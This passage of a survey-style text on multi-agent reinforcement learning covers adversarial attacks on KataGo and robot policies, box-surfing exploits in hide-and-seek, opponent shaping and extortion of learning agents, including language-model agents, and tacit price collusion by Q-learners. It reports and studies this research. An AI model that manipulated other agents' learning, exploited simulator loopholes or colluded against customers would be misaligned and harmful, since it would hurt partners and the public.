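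Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison has limits. Four of the five games are similar, only one method represented each family of specialised methods, and training stopped after 10 million steps, when all the methods still seemed to be improving. Later results also favour policy gradients. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* introduces VRPO, a policy gradient variant whose exploitability was more than 15% below that of PPO and other policy gradient methods, using about 5% more computation. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

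### Adversarial policies

A deployed policy usually doesn't change, so an attacker who can play against it repeatedly faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). Their victims were published policies that had trained in self-play for at least 680 million steps. The attackers trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of that, and could observe the victims' actions but not their networks.

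In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86%, although it never stood up and simply fell to the ground in a contorted position. Limpness alone was not enough, because a blocker that applied no force to its joints won less than 1% of games. To find out how the attack worked, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner:

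| | Ordinary blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner sees the blocker** | 47% | 86% |
| **Runner can't see the blocker** | 78% | 1% |

The adversary therefore won because its posture produced observations that the runner's network handled badly. The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where an agent that falls over loses at once. There the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. It did very well against one victim but worse than ordinary opponents did against two others.

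Further training against the adversary protected the runner only from that adversary. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found a new adversary that won by physically getting in the runner's way.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

These robots played worse than people would, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested that explanation on KataGo, the strongest public Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search is measured in visits per move, and with a few thousand visits KataGo is far stronger than any human.

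Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and then KataGo with more search.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and beat it in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. After the researchers added a rule that prevented such passes, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

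A second adversary, trained against the patched KataGo with about 14% of KataGo's training compute, lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won every game when the patched KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched version, it still won 72% of games at ten million visits, where each move can take over an hour. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until just before the capture.

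This adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs, so the ranking is circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

### How far the defences held

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games from ring positions. The original attack stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further and raised its win rate to 47% at 4,096 visits.

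Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had more than doubled by then. The second was nine rounds in which they trained the victim against the latest adversary and then trained an adversary against the new victim. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the way convolutional networks process the board piece by piece. New attacks beat all three:

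| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Freshly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

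In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks all use rings, whose shapes vary in ways that hardly matter to a human defender. The defended networks had apparently learned to recognise particular rings but not rings in general.

The defences did make attacks harder. The freshly trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because the attacker may have been poorly trained. Three of the nine intermediate victims seemed to resist the adversaries trained against them, yet the final adversary beat them too. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck during training.

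Since the new network type didn't help and other Go programs have the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only itself faces opponents with its own blind spots, so it may never need to defend a ring properly. Their results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because every program they tested had learned by self-play.

If self-play makes policies exploitable, training against a more varied population should help, and some evidence suggests it does. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods on a two-player game by training an exploiter against each finished policy. Policies from league training and PSRO were mostly harder to exploit than one trained by single-player PPO. The exploiter still won more than half its games against each of them, so none was close to an equilibrium.

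Another approach is to look for many different weaknesses at once, as Samvelyan (2024) did in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* for TiZero, a strong football-playing policy. The method divides the pitch into 160 cells, repeatedly alters game situations, and keeps for each cell the situations where TiZero performs worst relative to a reference policy.

Self-play agents may also be fragile if the rules change. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary blocked some of the agents' actions in small poker games. In the largest game, the adversary's blocking was 4.8 times as effective as random blocking, and further training did not help the agents recover.

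### Hide-and-seek

Competition can also produce skills that nobody specified, because each side's progress gives the other a harder problem. Researchers call this an autocurriculum. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues studied it in simulated hide-and-seek between teams of one to three agents (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019).

At each step, every hider received 1 if the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. The hiders had a preparation period at the start, when the seekers couldn't move. The area contained boxes and ramps that agents could move and lock in place, but the reward did not mention them. New strategies appeared in this order:

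| Training games so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| 0 | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps far away before building |
| About 380 million | Seekers "surf" on boxes to the shelters |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

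The seekers learned to push a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride it to the shelter. Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps. The simulator let agents push themselves in any direction even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker that gripped the box beneath it could carry it along.

The mistake was in the transition function, which allowed a movement the designers had not intended. The reward was not at fault, since it rewarded seekers for seeing hiders and the surfing seekers did see them. The designers had anticipated a different loophole and added a penalty of 10 for leaving the play area. Checking the reward function is therefore not enough, because agents optimise it by whatever means the simulator allows. Surfing learned this way would be useless to a robot in a real building.

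To the agents, the flaw was part of how the world worked, so the result doesn't show that they recognised a bug or wanted to cheat. It also doesn't show that competition will reveal every flaw. With small training batches, the agents never learned to lock the ramps, and in less varied surroundings fewer strategies appeared. KataGo's much longer self-play did not teach it to defend against the ring attack.

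Developers who watch only the reward may also miss a new strategy. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues tracked changes in strategy by recording how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

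## Mixed motives: social dilemmas and shaping other learners

In hide-and-seek, Go and poker, one side's gain is the other's loss, so opponents have no reason to cooperate. Drivers at a junction and countries that share a fishery can benefit from cooperating, but each may also gain by letting the others give way or fish less. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

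The one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, is the simplest example of a social dilemma. Defecting is the best response to either action, so independent learners move towards defecting and end up with 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

### When repetition can sustain cooperation

If the agents play many rounds and remember them, each can make its cooperation depend on the other's. Suppose both cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect for ever. An agent that keeps cooperating gets

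3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3 / (1 − γ)

An agent that defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ / (1 − γ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, which simplifies to γ ≥ 0.5. If γ is the chance that the game continues after each round, cooperation can last when that chance is at least 50%. The threat is credible because once both agents are defecting, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone.

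Under permanent retaliation, one mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat is more forgiving. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's last move. But its milder punishment is also a weaker deterrent. An agent that defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates again gets 5 and 0 in those two rounds, instead of 3 and 3. Cooperating throughout is at least as good only if 3 + 3γ ≥ 5, so γ must be at least 2/3.

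Neither strategy works if both agents know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Cooperating in the round before it then can't change what happens in the last round, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Cooperation is also never the only equilibrium, because always defecting remains one for any discount factor γ. When the agents are patient enough, the repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, a result known as the "folk theorem". Convergence to any equilibrium at all is therefore a poor goal in such games.

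### Why learners miss the cooperative equilibrium

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of naive learners, meaning agents that follow their own gradient and treat the other's policy as fixed. Each agent could remember the previous round. Mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 and mutual defection gave each −2, while a lone defector got 0 and the cooperator got −3. Cooperation is possible under these payoffs if the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, and the researchers used 0.96. Over 50 runs, the learners still averaged −1.98, close to the −2 they would get from constant defection.

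A small calculation with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows why. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability 0.5 + k/2 after agent 2 has cooperated, and 0.5 − k/2 after it has defected. The number k measures how strongly agent 1 reciprocates. Agent 2 ignores the past and cooperates half the time. If agent 2 cooperates slightly more often, its average payoff per round changes at a rate of

3.5k − 1.5

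This is negative unless k is above about 0.43. Agents with random initial policies barely reciprocate, so k is near 0 and agent 2 learns to defect.

Agent 1 could prevent this by reciprocating more, but its gradient doesn't move it in that direction. As long as agent 2 cooperates half the time, changing k has no effect on agent 1's average payoff. Reciprocating helps agent 1 only by changing what agent 2 learns later, and a naive learner's gradient doesn't include that effect. Meanwhile, agent 1 gains by cooperating less overall, so both agents drift towards defection before either has learned to reciprocate.

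### Dilemmas played out over time

In a fishery, cooperating is a way of behaving over months that an agent has to learn, rather than a single action as in a payoff table. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies this with two grid-world games, each played by two independent Q-learners.

In the game Gathering, two agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, and each apple grows back after a delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. This earns nothing directly but leaves all the apples to the attacker. After 40 million training steps, agents attacked more often when apples grew back slowly or when removal lasted longer.

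In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. Either can catch it alone, but both get a larger reward if they are close together when one catches it. The wolves hunted together more when this bonus was larger or when they could earn it from farther apart. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Leibo and colleagues then took policies trained in conditions that favoured cooperation and policies trained in conditions that favoured defection, played them against each other, and recorded the average payoffs in a two-by-two table. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack also produced versions of Chicken and the stag hunt.

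Payoff tables alone would not have predicted how changes to the learners affected their behaviour:

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More defection | More defection |
| More stored experience | Less defection | Less defection |
| Larger neural network | More defection | Less defection |

The first row is consistent with the repeated-game result, because patience makes cooperation possible only if the other agent punishes defection. In Gathering, the benefit of removing a rival arrives later, as uncontested apples, so a more patient agent values it more. The effect in the last row depends on which behaviour is harder to learn. Aiming at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, whereas hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. A more capable learner may therefore be more or less cooperative, depending on the task.

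*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used two games with five agents. In Cleanup, apples stop growing when waste fills a nearby river. Cleaning the river earns nothing, and an agent that leaves the orchard to do it gives up apples that others can take. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain. An empty spot with three or more apples nearby regrows one with probability 0.05 per step. With one apple nearby the probability falls to 0.005, and with none the spot stays empty permanently. Ordinary independent learners did poorly in both games.

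These experiments don't isolate the effect of group size, because Leibo and colleagues used two agents and Hughes and colleagues used five. Theory suggests two reasons why cooperation is harder in larger groups. Suppose each agent can give up 1 unit of reward to produce 3 units, which the group shares equally. With two agents, a contributor gets back 1.5 units, so it gains by contributing. With five it gets back 0.6, and with 100 only 0.03, so the incentive to defect grows. Defection also becomes harder to notice, because one defector lowers every other agent's reward by 0.6 in a group of five but by only 0.03 in a group of 100.

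If the agents notice a defection and all stop contributing forever after the first one, the discount factor required to sustain cooperation rises only from 0.17 with five agents to 0.33 with 100. In a large group, detecting and punishing defectors is therefore a bigger obstacle than impatience.

### Changing the rewards

A designer who controls the rewards can make cooperation more attractive. Hughes and colleagues used a model of fairness from economics, in which an agent with payoff rᵢ in a group of N acts as if it received

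rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The sums run over the other agents j. The α term penalizes an agent for having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy, and the β term penalizes it for having more, which they liken to guilt. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector's reward falls from 5 to 5 − 5β. If β is above 0.4, this is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so cooperating becomes the best response to a cooperator. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so the agents face the same equilibrium-selection problem as in the stag hunt.

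In Cleanup and Harvest, agents collect rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards fade. The guilt penalty worked in Cleanup, where groups of five learned to clean the river, with two agents doing most of the cleaning, but nearly all the agents needed the penalty. In Harvest, it was enough to give one agent in five the envy penalty. That agent learned to fine overharvesters with a beam that took 50 from the target's reward and 1 from its own. The others began to leave apples on the trees, although the fines destroyed much of the group's reward.

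Delaying the penalties removed the benefit, which suggests that the penalties help partly by giving agents an immediate signal of harm that otherwise shows up much later.

Jaques and colleagues (2019) instead gave agents an influence reward for having a causal effect on what others do. An agent compares its partner's action probabilities, given the action the agent just took, with their average over the actions the agent could have taken, and receives more reward when the two differ. This improved coordination and encouraged agents to send meaningful messages. But the reward does not depend on whether the influence helps the partner, so an agent could get it as easily by making a threat as by sharing useful information.

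Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined altruism and fairness in a single formula. For two agents with positive returns, each agent maximises

(α Rₛ^ρ + (1 − α) Rₒ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Rₛ is its own return and Rₒ is the other's. Here α sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ how much it tolerates inequality. With ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted average. Wei and colleagues used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 in Cleanup. An even split of 5 and 5 then has a value of 5, whereas 0 for the agent and 10 for its partner has a value of about 1.7, compared with 7 under the weighted average. The formula uses returns from the current step onwards, where Hughes and colleagues had used rewards already received.

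With Wei and colleagues' method, both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs of a two-agent version of Cleanup where cleaning failed half the time. With inequity aversion, both learned to clean in two runs, and with ordinary rewards they never did, even when each agent received the group's average. Agents trained with the new method also collected the most reward, 0.31 per step against 0.18 for the next best method. The new method did best in Harvest too, though that comparison used only one random seed. Wei and colleagues note that their agents tend not to punish free-riders.

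All these methods assume a designer who can set the rewards of some agents, and usually of all of them. This assumption holds for one company's fleet of robots but not for agents with different owners. Each owner would do better if guilt were built into the other agents' rewards but not into its own agent's, so choosing rewards becomes a social dilemma too. Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable".

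The Harvest result is a partial answer, because one modified agent changed the behaviour of four others. However, that agent needed to see everyone's rewards, and it relied on the environment giving it a powerful way to punish the others at little loss to itself.

### LOLA: differentiating through the other agent's update

Opponent shaping changes an agent's learning rule rather than its rewards, so that the agent chooses its policy partly for its effect on how other agents learn. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea with LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness").

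Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' policy parameters, and U₁ and U₂ their expected returns. A naive learner moves θ₁ along ∇₁U₁(θ₁, θ₂), where ∇₁ means the gradient with respect to θ₁. LOLA derives a different direction:

1. It assumes that agent 2 is about to take a naive step, Δθ₂ = η ∇₂U₂(θ₁, θ₂), where η is agent 2's step size.
2. It maximises agent 1's return *after* that step, U₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂).
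3. For a small step, this is approximately U₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂U₁(θ₁, θ₂).
4. It differentiates with respect to θ₁, including the dependence of Δθ₂ on θ₁ but treating ∇₂U₁ as fixed.

The resulting direction is

∇₁U₁ + η (∇₂U₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂U₂

The second part is new. The factor ∇₂U₁ gives the changes in agent 2's policy that would benefit agent 1. The matrix ∇₁∇₂U₂ describes how agent 1's parameters affect the direction in which agent 2 learns. Their product moves agent 1 towards policies that make agent 2 learn what is good for agent 1.

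In the earlier example, agent 1's ordinary gradient did not move it toward reciprocating. At k = 0, agent 1's payoff rises at a rate of 3.5 as agent 2 cooperates more, and agent 2's incentive to cooperate rises at the same rate as k increases. The extra term for k is therefore 3.5 × 3.5 × η = 12.25η, so agent 1 starts to reciprocate.

Memory is essential here because, in the one-shot game, the extra term pushes agent 1 further towards defection. Agent 2 gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector, so agent 1 can slow agent 2's drift towards defection by cooperating less.

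The term also stabilises matching pennies, where U₁ = xy and U₂ = −xy. It equals −ηx for agent 1 and −ηy for agent 2, so it pulls both agents towards even odds. The same pull stopped the spiralling in the simplified version of Ataraxos's update.

Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, close to full cooperation, and mostly played something like tit-for-tat. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, the average fell to −1.17. A separate test paired different kinds of learner:

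| Pair | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

A naive learner did better against LOLA than against another naive learner, but LOLA gained more. An agent therefore has a selfish reason to switch to LOLA, and two agents that both switch do best. A version of LOLA that anticipates a LOLA update instead of a naive one did no better than ordinary LOLA against a LOLA agent.

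LOLA needs second derivatives, which are noisy when estimated from samples, and it needs to know the other agent's parameters and return. LOLA agents cooperate less when they have to estimate those parameters from observed behaviour. In the Coin Game, an agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. LOLA agents with full access picked up their own colour about 80% of the time, while those that had to estimate the other agent's policy did so about 60% of the time.

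LOLA's model of the other agent is also wrong when both agents use LOLA, because each treats the other as naive. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. In the game of Chicken, two LOLA agents each drove straight ahead to teach the other to swerve. They averaged −85.96 in a version where a crash gives each driver −100, according to *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022).

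COLA corrects the inconsistency by making each agent's model of the other match how the other actually learns. SOS, another successor to LOLA, combines LOLA with a more stable learning rule, according to *LOQA* (2024).

### M-FOS: shaping over many updates

LOLA looks one update ahead. Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, learns to shape over many updates and needs no derivatives of the other agent's learning rule. It treats the whole training process as a second game, in which each step is an entire episode of the original one:

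1. M-FOS chooses a policy for the next episode, based on the policies or the play in the last one.
2. Both agents play the episode, and its return becomes M-FOS's reward for this step.
3. The other agent updates its policy in its usual way.
4. After many such steps, an ordinary reinforcement learning or evolutionary algorithm adjusts M-FOS to raise the total.

M-FOS can therefore sacrifice reward in early episodes if the other agent will learn something useful from them. These are average rewards in the same prisoner's dilemma, where constant cooperation gives −1 and constant defection −2:

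| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner did worse against M-FOS than it would have done by always defecting. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated reliably. It then alternated between defecting and a policy that rewarded cooperation just enough to get the learner to cooperate again. Because the learner changed its policy gradually, it was still cooperating when M-FOS began to defect.

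The result against LOLA is less robust. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with an evolutionary algorithm and with PPO, and reported the better result. M-FOS exploited LOLA when trained with the evolutionary algorithm, but when trained with PPO it scored almost the same as LOLA (−1.03 and −1.02, respectively).

### Extortion

William Press and Freeman Dyson had already shown in 2012 that a fixed strategy can exploit an agent that learns. Their strategies remember only the last round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one of them is:

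| Last round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 ≈ 0.85 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other agent cooperated | 7/26 ≈ 0.27 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever agent 2 does, these probabilities force the long-run average payoffs to satisfy

U₁ − 1 = 3 (U₂ − 1)

The extortioner's gain over mutual defection is thus three times agent 2's. Agent 2 can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's by three times as much. Agent 2's best response is to always cooperate, and the extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. Agent 2 earns 3 × 7/11 ≈ 1.91, and the extortioner earns 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 ≈ 3.73.

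The exploitation is visible only in the agents' separate payoffs. Judged only by how often agent 2 cooperates, the result would look like a complete success. The total payoff also looks good, since 5.64 is close to the 6 from mutual cooperation and well above the 2 from mutual defection.

M-FOS learned a policy close to this on its own when Lu and colleagues paired it with an agent that always plays a best response to M-FOS's next policy. Optimising harder doesn't help such an agent escape, because giving in is already its best response. It would have to refuse to cooperate and accept a payoff of 1 instead of 1.91 until the extortioner changed its policy. That works only if the extortioner is also learning, and a naive learner does not account for that possibility. Two extortioners do badly against each other because once both have defected, neither cooperates again.

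### Advantage Alignment

Later methods try to achieve reciprocity without exploitation, with less computation. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) assumes that agent 2 chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value to agent 2 and a larger β means a stronger preference for high-value actions. Agent 1 can then shape agent 2's behaviour by changing how valuable agent 2's actions are.

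The result is a small change to an ordinary policy gradient. If A₁ᵗ and A₂ᵗ are the two agents' advantages at step t, agent 1 replaces its own advantage with

A₁ᵗ + βγ ( Σ γ^(t−k) A₁ᵏ ) A₂ᵗ

where the sum runs over earlier steps k. The bracket is positive if things have recently gone better than expected for agent 1, and negative if they have gone worse.

Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9, and agent 1 considers an action with an advantage of −1 for itself and 3 for agent 2. If agent 1's only earlier advantage was 2, one step ago, the total is −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2) × 3 = 3.86, so it learns to take the action. If that earlier advantage was −2, the total is −5.86, so it learns to avoid the action.

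Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's extra term can be written as a product of the two agents' advantages, under a condition on how agent 2's policy is parameterised. Their agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with an agent that always cooperates, and an agent that always defects could not exploit them. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the version for larger groups, which sums the advantages of all the other agents.

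### Shaping with language models

LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Advantage Alignment avoids this growth, so Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) adapted it to language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. In one of their games, two agents repeatedly divide items. Each states how many it wants, and if the demands exceed the supply, the agents share in proportion to their demands. Suppose there are 10 hats, worth 10 each to one agent and 1 each to the other. If both demand all of them, they earn 50 and 5. If the second agent asks for none, the first earns 100. When the roles alternate evenly, each agent averages 50 per round if the one who values the hats less always asks for none, but 27.5 if both always demand them all.

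Ordinary reinforcement learning made several open language models greedy in this game, in a disguised prisoner's dilemma, and in a negotiation game with messages, despite their cooperative habits from earlier training. With Advantage Alignment, the models reached higher joint payoffs and stopped cooperating with greedy partners. The method needs every agent's advantages during training, which are easy to obtain when a model trains against copies of itself. After training, the model needs only its own observations to act.

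Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted M-FOS instead. Two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, played episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated after every episode, while the shaper updated after five and saw a running count of past outcomes. These are the average payoffs per round after training:

| Game | Each of two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
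|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not have the same effect, so the shaper's advantage did not come from extra information alone. The experiments used one small model that answered with single words or letters, and the researchers leave open whether larger models would be better shapers or harder to shape.

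### Does shaping promote cooperation?

The language-model results suggest that shaping moves the partner towards whatever behaviour gives the shaper the most reward. In the stag hunt, both agents have the same best outcome, so the partner benefits. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper does best by defecting while the partner cooperates, and the partner ends up with 0.10 per round, compared with 1.00 under mutual defection. This fits the definition of shaping in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), which describes it as acting to "manipulate" another agent's learning.

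Supporters can reply that exploitation depends on an imbalance between the agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS usually learns to exploit when trained against naive learners and to reciprocate when trained against another M-FOS agent. Extortion may therefore bring no advantage if every agent can shape the others. But the LOLA agents' crashes in Chicken show that this is not guaranteed. M-FOS's cooperation with itself also relied on a training schedule that gradually replaced naive partners with M-FOS agents, and independent developers might not follow such a schedule.

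Another reply is that a shaped learner may still be better off than it would have been otherwise. This held for LOLA's naive partner, which got about −1.5 instead of −2, and for the extorted agent, which got 1.91 instead of 1, but not for M-FOS's naive partner in the prisoner's dilemma.

In the Coin Game, M-FOS led a naive PPO learner to cooperate but did not cooperate itself. The learner came to collect more coins of its own colour, but Lu and colleagues report returns of 44.26 for M-FOS and −24.62 for the learner. That is a total of about 20, compared with about 41 for two M-FOS agents. The result is easy to misread, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes M-FOS as guiding the learner towards "socially optimal cooperation".

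Opponents can't shape an agent that has stopped learning, so freezing a policy before deployment is one defence. The defence is incomplete if the owner later retrains the agent on records of its interactions, as Garcia Segura and colleagues expect some owners to do. An opponent could then influence the next version without access to the training process.

### Testing with held-out partners

Cooperation between agents that trained together may be another convention that fails with unfamiliar partners. DeepMind's Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games released in 2021, tests for this. Researchers train a group of agents on a game, then mix some of them with background agents they did not encounter in training, and score the trained agents by their average return. Duque and colleagues used a version of Harvest from the suite and reported the best results so far.

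Such tests can expose agents that cooperate with constant defectors, as well as agents that fail to cooperate with those that would reciprocate. But the result depends on the background agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, constant defection scores 5 against an agent that always cooperates, while the extortion strategy scores 3.73 and tit-for-tat scores 3. A test that counts only the trained agent's return would rank them in that order. Background agents that retaliate would lower the defector's score.

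Melting Pot's background agents also don't learn during the test, so it can't show whether an agent manipulates learners. Piche and colleagues came closer by freezing an agent trained with Advantage Alignment and letting an ordinary learner train against it. The learner failed to exploit the agent and moved towards cooperation. M-FOS would pass both of these checks, because naive learners don't exploit it and they learn to cooperate with it. A complete test would therefore also report the learner's return.

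## Collusion between learning agents

Competing sellers also face a social dilemma, but their cooperation harms their customers. They collude tacitly if they keep prices high without an agreement, because each expects the others to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. Learning agents can come to collude this way even though each maximises only its own profit and nobody has told them to cooperate.

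### A market with two Q-learners

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two independent Q-learners set prices in a simulated market. Each agent sells one product, which costs it 1 per unit. Both set their prices at the same time in every period, and agent i sells the quantity

qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / ( exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 )

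Here 2 is the quality of each product, 0.25 controls how readily customers switch, and the final 1 represents customers who buy neither product. The agent's reward is its profit, (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ.

In the one-shot game's equilibrium, both agents charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.337 on each. If these were the only two prices, the agents would face a prisoner's dilemma:

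| | 1.93 | 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **1.93** | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| **1.47** | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

In the experiment the agents choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each agent sees only the two prices from the last period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and 3,375 values to learn. The agents don't know the demand formula and can't send messages.

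At first the agents choose prices at random, and they explore less as time passes. In the main experiment, an agent still picks a random price about 14% of the time after 500,000 periods. Training ends when both agents' preferred prices in every state have stayed the same for 100,000 periods. This takes between 400,000 and several million periods, depending on how much the agents explore.

Calvano and colleagues measure the result with the profit gain

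Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit per agent after training, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. If the agents earn 0.32 each, then Δ = (0.32 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.097 / 0.114, or about 0.85. This was also the average over 1,000 runs of the main experiment. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the average profit gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90.

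### The forced price cut

High prices could simply mean that the agents have learned badly. To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of trained agents and intervened:

1. Both agents start at the prices they have settled on.
2. The researchers force one agent to cut its price for a single period, to the level that earns the most against its rival's current price.
3. Both agents then follow their learned policies again.

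After one agent was forced to cut its price, the rival cut its own in the next period, and both then gradually raised their prices again. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. In most cases prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The agent forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases, and its discounted profits fell by 3–4% on average.

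After a small forced price cut, both agents lowered their prices further before raising them. This makes sense as punishment, but not as a simple drift back to the earlier prices.

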